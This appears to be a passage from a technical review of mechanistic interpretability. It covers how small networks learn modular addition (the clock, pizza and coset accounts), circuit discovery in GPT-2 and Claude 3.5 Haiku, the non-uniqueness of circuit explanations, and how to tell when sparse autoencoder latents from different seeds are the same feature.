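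Researchers can reject the gender and topic rules from the model's ordinary behaviour, because the model does not follow them when nobody intervenes. They cannot reject the carry rule this way, because it gives the right answer to every sum. In such cases, researchers also need to try the same kind of map on rules that the network could not plausibly be using, as Sutter and colleagues did with the numbers from 1 to 9. A high score means little unless they find that those implausible rules score much lower.

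## A recovered algorithm: how small networks learn modular addition

An alignment map can easily fit an algorithm that a network does not use, as the "carry" rule showed. That mistake is easier to avoid in a network small enough to analyze completely. The most thoroughly studied task for such networks is modular addition, which Nanda's small network turned out to do with trigonometry. In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a value called the modulus. With a modulus of 7, for instance, 5 + 4 makes 9, which wraps around to 2.

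In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible input pairs. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Memorised answers could not explain the accuracy on pairs outside the training set, so the network must have learned something more general.

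### Adding by rotating

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Write n for the modulus. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/n and 2π is a full turn. The steps are as follows:

1. Look up the cosine and sine of wa and wb for the two inputs a and b.
2. Combine them to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
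 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Give each possible answer c the score
 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

The sum wraps around automatically, because a full turn leads back to the same point. When the modulus is prime, as 7 and 113 are, the score reaches its maximum of 1 only for the correct answer.

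When n = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1, the number 5 is at the point (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 gives (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2. The score of each answer c is cos(2πk(9−c)/7).

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
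| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The correct answer leads the runners-up by about 0.38 with one frequency and by 1.60 with both. Counting k = 1 twice would give a lead of only 0.75. The second frequency adds more than that because its circle arranges the numbers differently, so 1 and 3, which are next to 2 on the first circle, are further from it on the second. Extra frequencies matter more for larger moduli, since a single frequency gives a lead of only about 0.0015 when n = 113.

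### Evidence from the weights and from training

Any list of 113 values, one per number, is the sum of a constant and waves of 56 frequencies. Nanda and colleagues broke the network's weights down this way. The vectors the network looks up for its inputs contained only six frequencies of any real strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the neurons to the output scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies.

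They then checked the intermediate steps by measuring the neurons' activations along the ten directions. The functions cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in these measurements. Five waves of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the final scores.

Ablations showed that the network relies on this structure. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network's loss much worse. Keeping only those frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Similarly, keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss, while removing those directions made the network do worse than if it had given every answer an equal chance. Ablations usually do some damage, so the improvements are strong evidence for the explanation, since they came from deleting what it leaves out.

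Nanda and colleagues also tracked the algorithm's development with two measures. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, and "excluded loss" is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising without the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network gradually switched to trigonometry, although its performance on new pairs hardly changed. The network then discarded what it had memorised, and its performance on new pairs jumped. The training procedure constantly shrinks the weights, which favours the trigonometric solution because it needs smaller weights.

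These measures show that the algorithm formed gradually, well before the network's accuracy on new pairs jumped. They did not predict the jump, because calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses.

Step 2 was the least complete part of the explanation. It requires multiplying one input's values by the other's, which a single ReLU neuron cannot do. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the MLP layer produces the result they measured, and interprets the neurons as performing numerical integration, in which a sum of many slightly shifted waves approximates the area under a curve.

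A very different network can also learn to add with waves. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a network that takes images of numbers and generates an image of the answer.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the algorithm above the clock and described an alternative that needs no multiplication. It starts with the same circle but averages the two points. The midpoint is

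½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The second factor points at half the angle of the sum. The first can be negative, which flips the midpoint to the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The region closest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name "pizza".

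The network still has to double the angle and undo the flips. It can do both with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score is approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. The factor shrinks the lead when the inputs are far apart on the circle. The table shows this for four sums that equal 2 modulo 7, using only k = 1.

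| Sum | Pizza factor | Lead with the clock | Lead with the pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 5 + 4 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0 + 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 6 + 3 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite, so their midpoint is the centre, which gives no information about their sum. A second frequency helps by placing the numbers differently. Adding k = 2 raises the pizza algorithm's lead on 6 + 3 from 0.08 to 0.76.

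Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. In one network, they fixed the attention layer to weight every token equally, so it could not multiply the inputs together. When they isolated a single circle in this network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network also failed on pairs with particular values of a − b, as a network using the pizza algorithm should. A network with ordinary attention showed no such dependence on a − b.

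Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify many more networks: how much the score of the correct answer depends on a − b, and whether a small change has the same effect on the scores when made to either input's vector. The effect should be the same in a pizza, which uses only the sum of the vectors, but generally not in a clock, where the effect of changing one input depends on the other. As they varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept, they found a sharp transition from pizzas to clocks.

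These results cover only networks that arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy did so. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those unexplained.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 has remainder 3 when divided by 7, and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the possibilities to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second narrows them to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on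 both lists. Each list is a coset, which here means a set of numbers with the same remainder.

A wave can pick out a coset, such as the set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 7. With a modulus of 91, a wave of frequency 13 has the same value for every number in such a set. But 59 and 113 are prime, so the numbers in those moduli can't be split into cosets this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a set of numbers that are close together on the circle for a given frequency. In the example with 5 + 4, the scores for k = 1 are positive for 1, 2 and 3, and those for k = 2 are positive for 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both sets.

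They prove that if a network's frequencies are chosen at random, a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to score the right answer well above the others. In clocks, pizzas and other networks that learn their own vectors for the inputs, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus. With a modulus of 66, all the designs also favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets, as expected if networks use remainders where they can.

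Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned input vectors are an exception, because they use every available frequency, and the number of frequencies is about half the modulus. Adding a layer or learned vectors sharply reduces how many they use, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

The evidence that first-layer neurons respond in waves is strong. McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, and in many settings accuracy did not fall. The waves alone don't support the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, because any neuron that responds in a wave will fire on an approximate coset, as they acknowledge in their proof. They also widened the definition to include approximate cosets after finding that networks often learned only one frequency with exact cosets and others without them. The growth in the number of frequencies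 is better evidence for the comparison, because it could have turned out otherwise.

### Discs and doughnuts

A follow-up by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, challenges the clock more directly. It examines all the neurons of one frequency together, since their joint activity over all pairs of inputs forms a shape. Before ReLU, a typical first-layer neuron receives

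cos(wa + s) + cos(wb + t),

where s and t are fixed shifts called phases. If s and t are equal in every neuron, the shape is a flat disc made up of the pizza's midpoints. If they vary independently, it is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps a and b separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that under these conditions it cannot be the clock's circle of summed angles.

They then compared hundreds of trained networks of four designs. Networks with ordinary attention, which were thought to be clocks, mostly formed discs, as did those with fixed attention. The clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published also formed a disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99 per cent of the variation. Only networks that received the two input vectors side by side, without adding or mixing them first, formed a torus.

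The formula for the phases also suggests why Zhong and colleagues' measures can mislead. When the phases are equal, the neuron's input equals 2cos(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b)/2 + s), which contains the pizza's factor, cos(w(a−b)/2). When the phases vary independently across many neurons, the dependence on a − b averages out of the final scores. A network can therefore produce the clock's scores without the clock's multiplication in the attention layer. The torus networks, which had no attention layer, looked like clocks on both measures.

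Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two attention designs use the same algorithm, but their own statistics are less clear. They measured the distance between the designs on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. The distance was 0.03 for where neurons fire most strongly, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 between either attention design and the torus networks. But it was 0.78, which they label a very strong difference, for Zhong and colleagues' measure of whether the two inputs have the same effect. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also carried a wave in a + b before ReLU, as one would expect if attention does part of the multiplication. These results are good evidence that the pure clock is rare in the first layer, but they don't show that the two designs compute the sum in the same way.

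### The same dispute over rearrangements

Researchers have had a similar dispute about networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. Addition with a fixed modulus is also a group, so one explanation might cover both tasks.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed such an explanation in *A Toy Model of Universality*. A network looks up a matrix for each of the two rearrangements, multiplies the matrices, and gives each possible answer a score that is highest when that answer's matrix matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock is a special case. In the researchers' main network, two families of matrices accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the scores. They could also recover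 the product matrices from the neurons, and ablating the larger family's product raised the loss from almost nothing to 7.55. But when they trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seeds, the networks learned different families and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that networks share a general method but differ in the particular features they learn.

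Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Instead, they found that nearly every neuron sorts rearrangements into cosets, in this case sets of rearrangements that have something in common. Suppose a neuron detects whether the combined rearrangement moves an object from place 5 to place 1. This happens if the first rearrangement moves the object from place 5 to some intermediate place and the second moves it from that place to place 1. The neuron takes the number for the place where the first rearrangement puts the object and subtracts the number for the place from which the second moves an object to place 1. The result is zero exactly when the two places match.

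ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so a single neuron misses some of the mismatches. Stander and colleagues reasoned that an absolute value would work better. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value in 128 trained networks, accuracy was perfect and the loss fell far below its original level. If the networks worked by multiplying matrices, there would be no reason to expect this result.

The two accounts are closer than they seem, because 25 checks of the form "does the object in place j end up in place i?" give the 25 entries of the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Someone could therefore recover a product matrix from the neurons' combined output even if the network never multiplied two matrices. The evidence that the network has the product supports both accounts, but the test with absolute values favours Stander and colleagues' account of how the network computes it.

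Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both accounts incomplete. In their account, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, and the neurons compare pairs of those vectors. They put explanations to a demanding test by turning them into programs that guarantee a network's minimum accuracy without trying every input. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained, and did so three times faster than checking every input. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee.

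### What counts as the same algorithm

Whether two of these networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. If the algorithm is "put the numbers on several circles and choose the answer that fits all of them", then clock and pizza networks both use it. If the description includes how a network combines two points on a circle, they differ. If it also includes the frequencies, even two networks with the same design may differ because they were trained from different random seeds.

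The mathematical terms used to describe a network also affect how simple it looks. Networks that learn modular multiplication had seemed to use a mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they looked this way because the analysis used waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, and the exponents add to 9. The powers repeat every 6 exponents, so 3⁹ is equivalent to 3³, or 27, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, as does 5 × 4 = 20. When one orders the numbers by their exponents, the network's weights again show only a few frequencies.

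McCracken and colleagues defend the broader description by comparing it to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connections. Programmers regard it as one algorithm even though they can store the list of places to visit in different ways. Researchers can also use the broader description to predict features of networks they haven't examined, such as roughly how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus. Yet McCracken and colleagues, using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what problem a system solves and how it solves it, place their account at the level of the problem. If so, it is compatible with the clock and the pizza, which are accounts of how networks solve that problem.

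Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could defend their focus on shapes by noting that researchers can measure them in hundreds of networks without interpreting each neuron. But researchers can't infer from a shape alone what later layers do with it. Chughtai and colleagues can say that a single formula using matrices describes every finite group, and Stander and colleagues can say that cosets predict what happens when researchers alter the neurons.

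Zhong and colleagues' more detailed description helps predict which sums will be difficult for a network and how some interchange interventions will turn out. Suppose a network uses a single circle with a modulus of 7, and a researcher copies the combined vector for 1 + 1 into a run on 6 + 3. If the network is a clock, nothing should change, because both sums equal 2 modulo 7. If it is a pizza, the answer should still be 2, but its lead over the next-highest answer should rise from 0.08 to 0.38. Interchange-intervention accuracy would miss this difference because it compares only final answers.

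## Circuits in language models and whether their explanations are unique

A network that only adds numbers is small enough to analyse completely. A language model uses the same weights for many different tasks, so researchers usually choose one behaviour and look for the circuit responsible for it.

### How researchers find a circuit

The field's standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "Mary and John were at the shop, and John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

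They first chose a measure of the behaviour, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which averaged 3.56. To remove the information the task depends on, they made contrast sentences from the same patterns with three unrelated names, so that no name appears twice and neither answer is right. They then ran the model on the original sentences, replacing one head's contribution at a time with its value from a contrast sentence. If the measure fell sharply, the head mattered. They first replaced what each head sends directly to the output, then what earlier heads send to the important ones, working backwards through the model.

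The heads they found seem to carry out a three-step algorithm. Some detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this information to stop later heads from attending to "John". The later heads, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The whole circuit has 26 attention heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues fixed every other head at its average over the contrast sentences. The measure was still 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's, so the circuit was largely faithful. The test covered only attention heads and left the MLP layers intact. The model could not do the task when the researchers removed every MLP layer after the first.

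A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them to get the answer. Either circuit would be perfectly faithful but only half of the explanation. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from GPT-2, the measure fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads took over. They therefore proposed testing completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking that the measure falls equally in both. The results were close for most sets of heads, but for the worst set they found, the results differed by 3.09, almost as much as the circuit's whole effect.

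Other researchers have since automated the search. A method called ACDC tests each connection between a model's parts and removes it if doing so changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients, which also guide training, to estimate the importance of every connection at once. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that such methods average over a set of examples and return one circuit, without checking that the model processes all the examples the same way.

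### Attribution graphs

An attention head may do many jobs, so a list of heads can be hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at Anthropic that traces a model's computation through dictionary latents instead. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model arrives at its answer to a single prompt. The steps are as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the outputs of the MLP layers from there onwards.
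2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. The result is a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.
3. For the prompt of interest, add error terms that make up the difference, and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The replacement's output now matches the original's exactly.
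4. Draw an arrow from each active latent to each later one that it affects. The arrow's weight is the first latent's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between the two.
5. Remove the latents and arrows that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes in the graph, which account for about 80 per cent of the behaviour.
6. Group latents with similar meanings by hand, then change them in the original model to see whether the effects match the graph.

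*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. The Texas latents and latents for "capital" together activate latents that promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents in the original model, the Texas latents became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step. The graph also showed a shortcut that operates alongside it.

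Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published cases from these successes. The exact match in step 3 does not guarantee that the replacement works the way the original does, because the error terms would force a match even if it didn't. The graph also cannot show why a head attends to one word and not another, because the attention patterns are fixed.

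In a joint review, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several organisations also write that a graph shows how a model computes 57 + 39 but not how it adds in general. Graphs for addition contain latents that act like entries in a lookup table, each covering certain combinations of inputs. Other researchers compared many sums and found evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry. Addition therefore has two quite different explanations, each supported by some evidence.

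### Counting every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine it uniquely, and the researchers applied this idea to explanations. They trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one.

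Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR with two middle layers of three neurons each. The first of their two strategies starts with a circuit and then interprets it. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A neuron can often take more than one label. For example, a neuron that outputs x₁ + x₂ has a value of 0, 1 or 2, so it is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "true" and an AND gate if only 2 does. They accepted a set of labels only if the labels were consistent from layer to layer. Even so, the circuits had an average of 535.8 acceptable interpretations each, or 45,543 across all 85.

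The second strategy starts with an algorithm and uses interchange interventions to look for it in the network. Tests of two algorithms for XOR found both, in 159 different mappings that all had perfect scores. These mappings were simple assignments of neurons to logic gates, whereas the theorem that a network can be mapped onto any suitable algorithm relies on unrestricted alignment maps.

Widening the middle layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates, which gives some reason to hope that a model with many tasks has fewer alternative explanations. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

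These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because the same algorithm in a different set of neurons counts as a separate explanation, and so does a working circuit with one unnecessary connection added. Still, the two algorithms that passed the second test are competing explanations, and the usual criteria give no reason to prefer either.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for a second circuit that shares few connections with the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* for the task of identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, adding a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. Out of about 32,500 connections, they found one circuit with 1,158 and another with 1,289. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit always scored the right name above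 the wrong one. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the connections that appear in at least one of them (the Jaccard index).

The penalty made low overlap more likely, but searches without it also gave varying results. Twenty such runs, which differed only in their random starting points, produced circuits averaging 987 connections, and only 20 connections appeared in every run. Among other methods, ACDC returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it examined the heads in a layer, and attribution patching did so when they changed the names in the sentences.

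### Interchangeable circuits or different ones

Circuits that look different may still perform the same computation. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about how often this happens.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a copying task in which a model sees five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and should produce the sixth. They ran ACDC separately on words from each of four frequency bands and on a mixture of all four. Three runs per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

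Most tests suggested that the circuits were not specialised for particular bands, although they had seemed to be. Connections that ACDC selected for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions did almost as well as the full circuits. When the researchers copied activations between inputs from different bands, these models switched to the other input's answer at least 94 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. Their tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when the difference is large.

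In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on the two more common ones, but circuits found on the more common bands scored only 71.7 per cent on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) kept the model and the task fixed and varied the analysis. It combined published options for seven choices an analyst must make, including how to score connections, what to replace the removed ones with and how to decide the circuit's size. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into the kind of short statement a company might file with a regulator, describing roughly which layers the behaviour depends on and how widely it is spread. The statements differed for 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common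 one, at 41.1 per cent, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next, at 28.5 per cent, to late layers.

| | Copying study | Indirect object study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models, 70 million to 1.4 billion weights | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Frequency of the words | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Circuits compared | 75 | 7,561 |
| Overlap in connections | 37 to 79 per cent (averages by model) | 4 per cent (median) |
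| Agreement on which examples a circuit gets right | 78 to 93 per cent (four larger models) | 60 per cent |

Mahale argues that the circuits are not interchangeable because their agreement, once corrected for chance, is close to zero. The correction uses Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. It was 0.015 overall and never rose above 0.047 at any circuit size.

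This correction explains part of the conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits were right on about 86 to 96 per cent of examples in the four larger models. Circuits that accurate would agree on roughly 76 to 92 per cent of examples even if their errors were unrelated, which is close to the observed agreement. So the observed agreement doesn't show that the circuits fail on the same examples. A low kappa doesn't show that circuits use different mechanisms either, because two circuits that share the same main mechanism but lack different minor parts may both do well and make unrelated errors.

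The studies also set different standards for which circuits to include. Apart from two runs on the smallest model, each of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and these chose the right name about half the time, no better than guessing between the two names. We can learn little about how the model does the task by comparing circuits that cannot do it. Mahale's circuits with 5,000 or more connections all led to the same statement, but random circuits of that size would too, because they include almost every part of the model.

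Mahale's most troubling results come from circuits of 500 to 2,000 connections, where 43 to 57 per cent of pairs still led to different statements. Chen and colleagues' two GPT-2 circuits are also in this range, and they barely overlap even though both get every answer right.

The choice of method also matters. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC for their main analysis. When they tried a gradient-based method at the same circuit sizes, its circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the four larger models' accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79 to 99 per cent. Mahale's grid used methods from the gradient-based family, so some of the variation may come from choices that are defensible but work badly.

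Both results would make sense if a model had one main mechanism for a task and each search returned a different, incomplete sample of it. The samples could then perform similarly but differ in where most of their connections lie. To test this on the indirect-object task, one could repeat Mahale's comparison with only the circuits that do the task well, and check whether the connections unique to one circuit also help the others.

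### Replies to non-uniqueness

Several explanations can be true at once. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms and make the same predictions. Similarly, Claude's answer about Dallas depends on both a two-step route and a shortcut. But they have to be compatible. A behaviour cannot depend mainly on early layers and also mainly on late ones. If circuits in both contribute, then neither is the full explanation it seemed to be.

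Another reply is that researchers don't need a unique explanation if they have one that predicts what the model will do. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 discards the repeated name, then repeating the other name should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence for the algorithm, but not for those 26 heads in particular, because any circuit that detects repeated names would lead to the same prediction. New inputs can't help with the XOR networks, because there are only four possible inputs and every candidate already gets them right.

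Prediction is also not enough for changing one behaviour without affecting others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that removing a circuit made of large components, such as attention heads, harms performance on other tasks as much as on the circuit's own task. Circuits made of neurons are more specific to their task, but few neurons recur across examples of that task.

Simplicity is the most natural criterion for choosing between explanations that fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues found that this criterion could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. The simplest circuit can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues found that three connections in GPT-2 were enough to get 86.7 per cent of the indirect object sentences right. These run from the input to the first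 MLP layer, from there to one late attention head, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that, in the intact model, this head lowers the scores of the names it attends to, and so works against the right answer.

The likely explanation is that the three connections give the head no way to select which words to attend to, so it lowers a name's score once for each time the name appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" gets the higher score. If this is right, the smallest circuit solves the task by a method that plays little part in the full model's answer.

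Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select. Their results show that requiring unanimity is too strict. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of a full circuit's accuracy, while those common to at least three recovered nearly all of it. But a majority vote works only if the runs are imperfect samples of one mechanism. If a model has two independent routes to an answer and each run finds only one, the vote will keep the route that more runs find and discard the other.

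## When two separately found features are the same feature

Taking a vote between several runs requires knowing when two runs have found the same thing. This is straightforward for circuits, because every connection in a model has a fixed place. It is harder for the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because two SAEs could learn the same latents in a different order, and more often they learn latents that are only similar.

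The simplest way to study the problem is to train two SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with the same data, and change only the seed that sets their starting weights. Any disagreement between the features they find then comes from the SAEs rather than the network.

### Three tests of sameness

Here, hⱼ is how strongly latent j fires on an input, and dⱼ is the direction it adds, scaled to length 1. There are three main ways to compare latent j in one dictionary with latent k in another.

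- **Same direction:** the cosine similarity dⱼ·dₖ is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.
- **Same firing:** the similarity is E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²]), where E is the average over many inputs. It is 1 when the two strengths are always in proportion and 0 when the latents never fire together.
- **Same effect:** the researcher removes each latent's contribution in a separate run of the network and compares how the output changes.

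Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that comparing latents by direction and comparing them by firing can give opposite answers, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Suppose a layer's activation vector is always (z, z), where z varies, and each SAE has one latent with direction (1, 0) and another with direction (0, 1). The first SAE's (1, 0) latent and the second's (0, 1) latent are perpendicular, yet both always fire with strength z. If the later layers use only the sum of the two coordinates, as the output neuron of network A does, then removing either latent also has the same effect.

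Two latents can also have the same direction but never fire together. This happens if each dictionary has one latent for poodles and another for all other dogs, and all four latents add the same "dog" direction. The poodle latent in the first dictionary then has a cosine similarity of 1 with the other-dogs latent in the second.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives a formula that combines direction and firing. Remove latent j from a layer and, separately, its partner k. The squared difference between the two changes to that layer, as a share of the squared size of the first change, is

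1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine, ρ is the firing similarity, and r is the partner's overall strength divided by the first latent's. Li counts two removals as equivalent if this kind of error is at most 0.25. Two latents of equal strength with c = 0.9 and ρ = 0.9 have an error of 0.38, so they fail although both scores look high.

Most studies count two latents as a match if the cosine similarity between their directions is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost never that close, so such a match is very unlikely to be chance. But at a cosine of 0.7, even if the two latents fire identically and their directions have unit length, replacing one latent's contribution with the other's gives a squared error equal to 60% of the original contribution's squared length.

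### Matching whole dictionaries

A researcher who compares whole dictionaries must also decide which latents to pair. Many-to-one matching pairs each latent in the first dictionary with its nearest neighbour in the second, so several may share a neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A₁ has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with B₁ and 0.80 with B₂, while A₂ has 0.85 with B₁ and 0.30 with B₂. Many-to-one matching pairs both A₁ and A₂ with B₁. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, because these similarities total 1.65, compared with 1.20 for the other one-to-one pairing.

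Neither method works well with feature splitting. Suppose one dictionary has a single latent for "dog", another has separate latents for "poodle" and "other dogs", and a quarter of the dog tokens are about poodles. All three latents add the same direction, and each fires with strength 1 on its own tokens.

| Pair | Cosine | Firing similarity | Error when replacing "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" and "other dogs" | 1 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
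| "dog" and "poodle" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

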